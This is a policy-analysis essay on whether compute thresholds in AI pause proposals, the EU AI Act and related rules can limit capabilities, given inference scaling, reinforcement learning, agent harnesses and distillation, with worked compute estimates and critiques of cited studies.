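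Because the treaty also bans possession, each reduction in the cap would outlaw models that people had trained and used legally the year before. The possession ban covers existing models, which Yudkowsky's falling ceiling does not, but it is much harder to enforce. The treaty's emergency plans would require states to be able to cut off access to a model that a company hosts. Governments have no comparable way to recall weights from private computers.

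Forum commenters also pointed out that the draft would require states to report "large concentrations" of advanced hardware but never defines "large". The omission matters because "advanced hardware" means any chip that could be used to build a system above the Danger Threshold, and a single A100 seems to qualify.

One commenter was more concerned about a proposal from the wider debate to exempt an international AI consortium from the cap. The treaty doesn't contain this exemption, though it would make a new agency responsible for research on highly powerful systems. The commenter argued that the case for a cap is that nobody knows how to build such systems safely, so it makes no difference who builds them. If the threshold is low enough to cross safely, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects. If it is high enough that crossing it may be dangerous, the consortium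 would be in danger too. A single consortium could at least work slowly, without competitors to beat, but it still wouldn't know how to make the system safe.

### The objection that progress doesn't need bigger runs

In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, Eevee (2024) invited objections on the Effective Altruism Forum that November. One respondent, David T, thought PauseAI aimed to stop language models from getting bigger, and found the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" unclear. PauseAI had published its three tests more than six weeks earlier, but the ability test is vague enough that he had a point. He also warned that a ban on scale might push companies to improve performance in other, riskier ways. Matrice Jacobine similarly complained that PauseAI's rhetoric centred on scaling language models and did not acknowledge the other ingredients of general AI.

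Another comment on the forum applied the objection to inference. The commenter argued that PauseAI began when progress came from training bigger models, and seemed to assume that stopping those training runs would stop progress. More of the gains now came from computation at the time of use, the commenter said, and anyone with enough chips could already exploit this, so inference needed rules as well. By then, OpenAI had announced its reasoning model o1 with a chart of scores on a hard mathematics test. According to Forethought, the chart showed scores rising with more computation for either reinforcement learning or inference.

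Supporters of a pause answered some of this in Eevee's thread, though not in PauseAI's name. Greg Colbourn replied to Jacobine that the danger does not come from language models alone, but also from "System 2" architecture (slower, more deliberate reasoning) and embodiment, both of which he thought were well on track. This may be a good reason to want a pause, but it makes the size tests look weaker, because neither ingredient necessarily requires a run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A user called Pato told David T that models more powerful than GPT-4 are potential general AIs, and that the big companies are trying to build general AI. That is a reason to limit ability, but it leaves open how to apply the limit.

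PauseAI's proposal contains a better answer than either reply. Its ability test applies to training runs of any size, and its long-term policy states that some runtime innovations "could drastically change what can be done with existing models". But its suggested remedy is to restrict the publication of such innovations. That would not stop a company with an approved model and spare chips from giving the model more time on each problem, because the company would have nothing to publish.

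## Reasoning models and gains made while a model runs

Until late 2024, giving a finished model more time on a problem usually helped only a little. Then OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this kind of improvement an "inference gain" and distinguishes it from a "systems gain", which comes mostly from better tools and instructions around the model. Either can make an AI system more capable without changing its weights.

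### How extra computation becomes a better answer

A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it writes. If it has to answer a hard question immediately, it can use only a few tokens' worth of computation, but writing out intermediate steps gives it more. Its earlier text becomes part of its input, so it can split a problem into easier parts, build on a partial result, or start again after a mistake. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer, it does about a hundred times as much computation as it would for the answer alone.

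Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, compares training to an employee's education, and inference to the time the employee gets to do a job. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he says that a model asked for a report will by default write it in a single draft. With ten times the computation, it can criticise that draft, reorganise it and show only the finished version.

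Older models gained little from longer chains of reasoning because they lost track of the problem. Developers fixed this with reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics and programming problems with known answers. This is a form of post-training, but *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says it sometimes needs very little data or computation. The benefit can be large. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate that an ordinary model would need ten times as much training computation to match a reasoning model on certain science and mathematics tests.

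A developer can also run the model many times on the same problem and keep the best result. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time would have an 87% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. Real attempts are less independent, since a model that misinterprets a problem tends to do so every time.

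Benefiting from more attempts also requires a way to find the successful one. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, looked at results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's program-writing system. More attempts kept raising its success rate when a checker could test every program, but the rate eventually levelled off when AlphaCode could submit only ten and had to estimate which were best.

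Agents combine long chains of reasoning with repeated attempts. An agent is a model inside a harness that calls it repeatedly. The model chooses an action, such as running code, then reads the result and chooses the next action, sometimes for hours. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw, according to Goemans and colleagues.

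### Why a training threshold doesn't register this

Inference leaves the weights unchanged, so it adds nothing to a count of training computation. The earlier example model, with 100 billion parameters, took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and that figure stays the same whether its owner runs it for one second or one month on a question.

Counting inference separately might not reveal the heaviest use either. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes the example model 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. If a company used a million times that on one important problem, the total would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or one three-thousandth of the training computation. Ord told 80,000 Hours that anyone adding up a company's computing might miss such a use, because it looks like a million ordinary users. The company could also split parallel attempts between data centres, whereas a large training run usually needs its chips close together.

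Ord compares a training threshold to a law on automatic weapons, which regulates a class of object. With inference scaling, the danger depends more on how people use a model, so a regulator would have to monitor that use long after deciding that the model was small enough to train.

### From "derail" to "potentially undermine"

In an essay published by Forethought in February 2025, Ord used this as an argument against relying on training thresholds. If inference can substitute for training, a model trained below a threshold can perform like one trained above it. He offered a rule of thumb, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

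effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and then uses 10,000 times the normal computation for each answer. By Ord's rule, each of those four extra orders of magnitude equals 0.7 of an order of magnitude in training, so the model performs like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, close to the 10²⁷ he gives. Its training computation is well below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it performs like a model trained with well over the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in Biden's executive order.

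The essay's abstract says that rapid scaling of inference at deployment would "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds". Eight months later, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, said that it would "potentially undermine" measures that rely on thresholds. The report's section on thresholds changes "breaking" the strategy to "complicating" it, but keeps the example of a 10²⁴ model performing like a 10²⁷ one.

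The report adds that regulators need not abandon thresholds. Models trained with a lot of computation also benefit from inference scaling, so the most capable models will probably still be those with large training runs. This is a good reason to use a threshold to decide whom to inspect, because inspectors mainly need to find the leaders. It is a much weaker reason to rely on a threshold for a pause, which is supposed to keep abilities below some level. If every model improves by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but the pause has failed to keep abilities below that level.

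Ord's other reason, which helps both kinds of rule, is that inference techniques often reach a plateau where more computation no longer improves the result, and getting past it takes substantial research. He gives a counterexample from OpenAI, whose o3 model used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But the two are different models, so some of the improvement may have come from training.

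He also suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. A stop demand with this threshold could prevent companies from training new reasoning models of that size, but it would not limit how long they ran existing ones. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including inference in any measure of performance. Ord's original essay had considered this but objected that whether a model was over the limit would then depend on how someone used it.

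### A test of the argument on public scores

Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument in August 2026, during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose proposed agreement relies on training thresholds. He combined test results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of the computation used to train each model. His main comparison used four tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents.

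For each test, he sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens the model had written, then averaged the ten best scores in each band. Scores rose with more tokens at first, then flattened or fell. He repeated this for each half-year of model releases and found diminishing returns in every period. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens and could usually use more tokens before the gains stopped. The gain from each additional token showed no consistent trend.

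He then grouped the models by training computation, from 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP. Models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. If this pattern holds, a limit on training does limit what a model can do to some extent, and a 10²⁴ FLOP model may not be able to use as much extra inference as Ord's example requires.

Most of these comparisons are between different models, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. A model may write many tokens because it is struggling, which would flatten the curve even if more time helped each model. Models trained with more computation may also be newer and benefit from better methods.

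A cleaner comparison uses gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. Epoch AI estimates their training at about 5.5 × 10²³ and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so they fall on opposite sides of the 10²⁴ threshold in Miotti's draft treaty. The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service.

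Ruiloba Portilla finds that the larger model tends to have this advantage on harder tests. On the hardest problems, extra inference would then be a poor substitute for training, because a small model can't make good use of the time. He writes at one point in his conclusion that substitution works best on harder tasks, but his own comparison suggests the opposite.

### The price of a smaller training run

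Ruiloba Portilla's main estimate is that cutting training computation by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference computation, but his token counts don't support this. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25. He may have mistaken a factor of 14 for 1.4 orders of magnitude.

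The correction makes inference compute a better substitute for training compute. If replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute, then one order of magnitude of inference is equivalent to 0.71 orders of training, almost exactly Ord's 0.7. If it takes 1.16, the figure is 0.86.

A larger model also does more arithmetic for each token, so token counts don't measure computation directly. If developers divided a tenfold increase in training computation equally between more parameters and more data, the larger model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters. The smaller model's 14.4 times as many tokens would then take only 4.5 times as much computation. The larger of the two gpt-oss models took nine times as much computation to train as the smaller one but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters for each token. At that parameter ratio,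 14.4 times as many tokens would take about ten times as much computation. Longer chains of reasoning also take somewhat more computation per token, which raises these estimates. On this one test, then, a model trained with a tenth of the computation probably needs between five and fifteen times as much computation for inference to do as well.

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 how far developers could trade between computation used to train a model and computation used to run it, and found that this depends heavily on the task. Ruiloba Portilla describes his result as consistent with their estimate. It still is after the correction, though towards the end of their range that requires less computation. The last column below applies Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates to a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

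| Task | Extra computation per answer | Saving in training computation | Training level a 10²⁴ FLOP model could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or very particular skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times | About 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Tasks with step-by-step reasoning, or that divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times | About 10²⁶ FLOP |
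| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check and many cheap attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP |

Ord's example of a 10²⁴ model performing like a 10²⁷ one is realistic only in the case in the table's last row, and even then it would take more inference than he assumed. Villalobos and Atkinson saw such large savings only for programming problems and formal mathematical proofs, and they reached the figures partly by extending a curve well beyond their data. On a set of easier mathematics problems, the gains levelled off even with unlimited checking.

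These estimates also predate reasoning models. How much room remains for the trade depends on how much inference a model already uses, and a model that spends 10,000 tokens on each answer has already used some of that room. But reinforcement learning has made long chains of reasoning far more useful than they were in 2023. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* still describes the trade as limited, often to a few orders of magnitude.

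Ruiloba Portilla's study doesn't cover repeated attempts with selection, which the last row depends on and which he says deserve further study. His results therefore count against Ord's argument when a model makes a single long attempt at a test question, but hardly at all when a company makes a million attempts at a program and can check them reliably.

Some small models have come close to large ones. Goemans and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B matched OpenAI's much stronger reasoning model o3-mini when researchers had the small model repeatedly combine and improve its own attempts. Qwen3-4B has about 4 billion parameters, 0.4% of the number PauseAI's size test allows. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

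### Three gaps in the rules

At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Caparelli Piochi argued in *The Inference Gap* that existing rules miss three things. The first, which he calls threshold decoupling, is Ord's argument that a model with a small training run can match the leaders if it thinks for longer. The second is "evaluation staleness", where testers examine a model with one inference budget and customers then run it with a larger one. The third is reasoning opacity, because companies often hide a model's chain of reasoning from outside auditors. The paper adds that even a visible chain may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

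His example of decoupling is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that matched the scores OpenAI had reported for o1. Training it took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the AI Act's threshold. R1 is good evidence that a model below the threshold can perform as well as leading models, but it doesn't show how much of that performance came from inference, because R1 also had extensive reinforcement learning and an efficient design.

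For each gap he proposes a reform:

- Providers would declare the longest reasoning that customers can request in a single call to the model.
- Testers would look for dangerous abilities at the highest inference budget available to users.
- Companies would keep full records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses and show them to auditors on request.

None of these reforms would halt anything, although the second could serve as a pause's test of whether a model is too capable. The first fits poorly with his own account of agents, in which a single task can involve hundreds of calls, because a limit on each call would do little to limit the total. With the example model, 300 calls of 10,000 tokens each take 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Ten million such tasks would use as much computation as the model's training, even if every call stayed within its declared budget.

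Caparelli Piochi accepts that declared budgets work only where a provider controls the machines. For models with published weights, he would rely on developers to disclose the budget in their documentation, but users could still exceed it.

### A higher score with the same weights

In September 2026, ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of general reasoning, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 test. The test puts an AI system in unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores how efficiently it solves them compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on a second one, the Provider Adapter, with no retraining of the model between the two.

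On the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long, so Astra doesn't have to work out the game again on every turn.

More reasoning also helped, at least on the standard harness, where Astra scored 17.5% on the low setting and 62.7% on the highest. The highest setting also cost less, about $26,000 compared with $38,000, perhaps because better planning saved moves. But the harness mattered more. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when reasoning was set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this was 34 points higher than the standard harness at full reasoning.

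Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, less than the 62.7% run. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. The improvement therefore came from the system around the model, and it took less inference. A threshold on training would not have stopped it, nor would limits on how much computation people may use to run a model or how fast they may run it.

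OpenAI had found something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping past reasoning and condensing long conversations raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in reporting higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the general finding.

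The comparison is evidence that a regulator can badly underestimate a finished model by testing it with the wrong software. It does not show that a good harness can add 37 points to any model. OpenAI trains its models to work with their past reasoning available, and the standard harness withheld that reasoning from Astra. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most work.

### What a pause on training would still hold back

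If governments had halted all training, including post-training, but let companies keep running their existing models, those models could still have performed better with more computation at inference. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that extra inference could improve an existing model by about half a GPT generation on most language tasks, and by a full generation on problems that divide into steps. They put the gap between successive generations at about a factor of 100 in training computation. On tasks where answers can be checked easily and reliably, the improvement might be one and a half or two generations. These gains would build on whatever the model could already do, and most would level off.

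These gains would also be hard to offer to many customers, because if each answer takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can produce only 1% as many answers. A company that used its best settings for a few internal projects could therefore move well ahead of what it sold, while ordinary customers might notice little. Villalobos and Atkinson expected this in 2023 and suggested that AI companies might use models run this way to speed up their own research. A pause that covered only training would permit that research.

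The pause would hold back progress more in work that depends on facts the model never learned, or on judgement that nobody can easily check. A thousand drafts of a legal strategy are of limited use if the only way to find the best one is to try it in court. The pause would hold back progress much less in programming and formal mathematics, where answers are easier to check. Villalobos and Atkinson also mention hacking and chip design as tasks where easy checks may be possible. An attacker can often test an exploit on a private copy of the target software, discard thousands of failures and keep the one that works.

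## Post-training, reinforcement learning and distillation

Reasoning models can use extra time well because their developers trained them to, mostly after pre-training. Before these models appeared in late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A stop demand that counted only pre-training would then have missed around 1% of the total. Reinforcement learning has since made post-training larger and much more useful, and companies can apply it to models they already have.

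### How a base model becomes a reasoning model

A base model has read many worked solutions in its training text, so it can already write something that looks like reasoning, though the result is often wrong. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning it on examples of long solutions. Reinforcement learning then repeats a cycle:

1. The developer picks a problem whose answer software can check, such as a calculation or a program that has to pass a set of tests.
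2. The model writes several attempts, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. The software scores each attempt.
4. The training program changes the weights to make the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely.
5. The updated model moves on to the next problem.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets four right. With one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it, and these differences set how strongly training makes similar attempts more or less likely. If attempts in which the model checks its work or abandons a bad approach succeed more often, training makes them more common, without anyone having to show the model how to do these things.

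The method needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 28% chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts. The developer can generate more attempts, which takes more computation, or choose easier problems. Reinforcement learning therefore builds on pre-training rather than replacing it. If new pre-training were halted, companies would be left to improve the best base models they already had, and that work could continue for some time.

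### Why the computation is hard to count

Step 2 of the cycle is inference and step 4 is training, which takes about three times as much computation per token. If developers train on every attempt, writing the attempts accounts for a quarter of the computation. But developers discard some attempts, including those for problems that the model always or never solves. If they train on one attempt in three, writing and training take equal amounts of computation, and if they train on one in ten, writing takes 77%.

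The forum discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that pre-training DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with 37 billion parameters active for each token and 15 trillion training tokens. For a model of this size, 16 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to generate and 3.6 × 10¹⁶ to train on. Doing this for a million problems would take 4.7 × 10²² FLOP, or about 1.4% of the pre-training compute. Matching the pre-training compute would take around 70 million problems, or many passes through a smaller set.

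These quantities are examples, not DeepSeek's own figures, and estimates of DeepSeek's total compute are too imprecise to show how much it used for reinforcement learning. Caparelli Piochi's estimate for the original R1 is 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the 6 × N × D rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ for pre-training. The difference, 0.2 × 10²⁴, is smaller than a 10% error in the pre-training figure. Developers' published records are better evidence, but the post-training shares for EngGPT2 (under 2% of chip-hours) and Olmo 3 (16% of days) include ordinary fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning.

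Chip-hours and days are also poor measures of FLOP. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its attempts one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching weights from memory instead of calculating. They may also be idle while tests run. An hour of reinforcement learning can therefore involve much less arithmetic than an hour of pre-training on the same chips.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula that shows the problem:

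computation = number of chips × time × top speed × average share of top speed achieved

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed a limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. A thousand A100s running for 30 days would perform about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% of top speed, but only 8 × 10²² at 10%. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the hours but not the speed couldn't tell whether the run broke the limit.

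### Why GPT-5 probably needed less computation than GPT-4.5

Each whole-numbered GPT model used to take roughly 100 times as much training computation as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. But Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less computation than GPT-4.5.

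The main reason Epoch AI gives is that, with the new methods, tripling post-training computation improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training computation, and post-training cost about a hundredth as much. In its example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. If the same $2 million is spent on the new methods, the model needs only $20 million of pre-training to reach the same performance, and the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between tests.

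OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or used the savings to post-train a smaller model for much longer, but Epoch AI argues that either would have taken too long. A larger model takes more time and computation for each attempt, new methods need many experiments, and developers have to write or collect good problems. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic, whose models had been better at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Outsiders have inferred all these reasons, although they fit the products that OpenAI released.

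If governments had banned training runs larger than GPT-4.5's just after that model came out, OpenAI could still have legally trained GPT-5, which was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. A ban on models more capable than GPT-4.5 would have covered GPT-5 only if someone had forecast its abilities or measured them during post-training.

Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its training run was smaller. It bases this on OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development, which rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A cap on all of a company's research and development computing would therefore have held back GPT-5 more than a cap on each training run.

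Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the fall in training computation and probably use more than GPT-4.5. It cited an estimate that companies could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pre-training, post-training would match it after eight months. Four months later, post-training would be ten times pre-training, and the whole training run would be 5.5 times as large as it was at eight months. Companies could keep this up only by buying chips at the same pace, so in September 2025 Epoch AI expected such growth to last not much more than another year. It also said that a shortage of good pre-training data or of tasks for reinforcement learning could upset the forecast. GPT-6 Astra came out a year later, but checking the forecast would require a reliable figure for its training computation, not just its test scores.

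If post-training grows as Epoch AI expected, a limit on total training computation would become somewhat more effective again, since the best models would again need the largest totals. A limit on pre-training alone would become less effective, because it would miss half the computation once the two stages used equal amounts, and 91% if post-training used ten times as much as pre-training.

### Training a model on its own best work

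Ord's Forethought essay also argues against training thresholds on a second ground, distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which is usually larger or slower. A company lets a model think for a long time, keeps its best answers, and trains a model of similar size to give answers of that quality without the long reasoning. It then lets the new model think for a long time, which produces still better answers, and trains the next model on those. Ord calls the long thinking "amplification" and the whole process "iterated distillation and amplification".

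Long reasoning is hard to offer to many customers because the company pays for it with every answer. Distillation largely solves this problem, since the company pays for the long reasoning once, to train a new model that answers quickly. If a pause permitted small training runs, a company could use distillation to turn an expensive internal ability into a cheap product.

Ord's example of the process working is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. Its network estimated, for a given position, which moves were promising and who would win. A search program used thousands of these estimates to explore possible continuations, which made the combined system a much better player than the network alone. DeepMind had the combined system play 25,000 games against itself, then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and who had won. The improved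 network made the next search better, and DeepMind repeated the process.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol and had taken months to train. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. When it used search to look ahead, it had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Distillation had taught the network to play at about the level of a human professional without search, with a rating of 3,055, and search added more than 2,000 points.

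Every game of Go ends with a winner, so DeepMind could tell which moves had led to a better result. Software can similarly check a language model's answers in mathematics and programming. For essays, Ord suggests generating many, editing them several times and keeping only those that score best for originality, insight and lack of errors. But those scores depend on the scorer's judgment, and if the scorer favors confident nonsense, each cycle would train the model to write more of it.

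Ord is unsure that the process would work for language models. It might stop improving after a few cycles, take too long, or need a larger model each time. It might also require years of engineering. But he claims that it offers a plausible way to raise abilities quickly, and that people outside the company might not notice.

### Cheaper answers and smaller models

Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of this process in public data. The company would need a lot of good reasoning text to train on, so he first measured how quickly the price of running models had fallen. Artificial Analysis publishes the number of tokens each model writes to complete a fixed set of tests. He multiplied that number by each model's price per token, then tracked the cheapest model that reached various scores. The cost fell by a median factor of 73 per year. At that rate, reasoning text that cost $1 million to generate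 would cost about $14,000 a year later.

The figure of 73 is very imprecise. When he gave more weight to the score levels with the tightest estimates, he got 32,000 per year, mainly because the expensive early model o1 distorted one level. Without that level, the weighted figure was 27. He also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate of between 9 and 900, with a median of 50. All of these figures suggest a rapid fall, but they measure prices, so some of the fall could come from companies accepting lower profits.

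These figures also measure the cost of matching a score some model has already reached. Ord's process needs better answers than a company's current model normally gives, and getting them means running a recent model for a long time. The price of last year's best work may fall 73-fold while work at the limit of current ability stays expensive. The figures are therefore better evidence that companies can cheaply copy existing abilities into new models than that they can keep extending those abilities.

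His second piece of evidence is that developers are making models smaller than the compute-optimal size, which is the size that gives the best result for a given amount of training computation. By the 6 × N × D rule, training a model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes as much computation as training one with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The smaller model may be slightly less capable, but it takes half as much computation to generate each token. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the ratio of models' size to the compute-optimal size has fallen to about 0.58 of its previous value each year, halving roughly every 15 months.

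One would expect this from a company that wanted to generate training data cheaply, but also from one that wanted to serve customers cheaply, as every AI company does. There may also be a lower limit on model size. He cites research by Huang and colleagues which found that a model below a certain size can't learn rare, complex tasks even with unlimited data, because the common tasks use up its capacity. If so, a company couldn't keep repeating the cycle with ever-smaller models.

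Ruiloba Portilla says his data show that the conditions for Ord's process exist, but not whether any laboratory is running it. He still considers this argument a more serious challenge to training thresholds than Ord's first argument, which is about extra inference for users.

### What European law counts

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers measuring a model against the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

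Developers must also count the computation used to generate training data that isn't public, even if they discard most of that data. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The same reasoning would cover failed attempts in reinforcement learning. Developers can leave out safety testing, exploratory research and the training of separate models that score attempts. In distillation, they can also leave out the training of the parent model, but they must count the computation used to generate its outputs unless those outputs are public.

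These choices can change the total greatly. Suppose a company has a parent model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and uses 500 billion parameters for each token. The company uses it to generate a trillion tokens, then trains a new 30-billion-parameter model on them.

| What the count includes | Total for the new model |
|---|---|
| Training the new model only | 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| The above, plus writing the training data | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
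| The above, plus training the parent | 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The Commission would use the total in the middle row, which is well below its threshold. If the company published the data, the total would fall to the one in the first row. A stop demand with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, like the one in Miotti's draft treaty, would allow the new model if the first row's total were used and forbid it if the middle row's were used.

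The Commission also treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, even after release, so the computation would add up if a company repeated Ord's cycle on one set of weights. A model that took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train and another 10²⁴ for each cycle would exceed the threshold on the seventh cycle. A limit on the computation in each training run would not apply, because no single cycle would come close to the limit.

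But a company might keep the model to itself. Ord objected in February 2025 that the Act required oversight only once a company deployed a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, published five months later, developers should estimate total compute before pre-training starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. The Act's definition still excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. Under the guidelines, internal use counts as a market release if it is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. A model that only produced training data for its successor might fit either the research exclusion or the description of internal use that counts as a release.

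The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says it will base enforcement on them, with fines possible from August 2026. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The threshold seems less likely to last. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

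### A 10²⁵ FLOP model with more reinforcement learning

Suppose a company trains a model with exactly 10²⁵ FLOP and then uses another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵. The original model was at the Act's threshold but not above it, so the extra training triggers the presumption of systemic risk. The company may continue training, but it must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

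The European Commission accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. That margin could matter here, because an estimate of 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be below the threshold and the true total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ is only 26% higher. A developer couldn't choose the low figure for convenience, but an honest mistake of this size would be within the rules.

The result is different if another company does the reinforcement learning. The Commission normally treats an outside company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Here a third is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the reinforcement learning used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the second company would normally have none of a provider's duties. Its model would have the same total training computation as in the first case and could have identical weights.

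Under the rule, companies that don't know how much computation the original model took, and can't estimate it, use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original counts as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²², if it doesn't. The original model in this example doesn't exceed the systemic-risk threshold, so the lower figure would normally apply. The reinforcement learning would take 60 times that much computation, so the second company would become a provider because it didn't know how much computation the original took.

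California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The example model reaches only 12% of that, including all its reinforcement learning. To reach the threshold, the developer would have to use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, nine times the compute of the original training.

The Commission set the one-third rule to decide who has to do the paperwork, and says that few modifications currently reach that threshold. The rule would be a very loose limit in a stop demand. Under the old ratio of 100 to 1, a model of this size would have had about 10²³ FLOP of post-training, and the rule would let an outside company add more than 30 times that amount to an existing model.

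## Anthony Aguirre's caps on training and on running speed

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, published in March 2025, proposes limits on how much computation companies may use to train AI systems and on how fast they may run them. Aguirre is a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter. He wants to prohibit superintelligence and to keep companies from building full artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

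Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* gives starting values for both limits. Governments would cap the total computation behind any model output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the rate of that computation at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. An H100 chip has a nominal top speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s, so the rate cap equals about 101,000 H100s at full use. Together they would reach the total cap in about 116 days.

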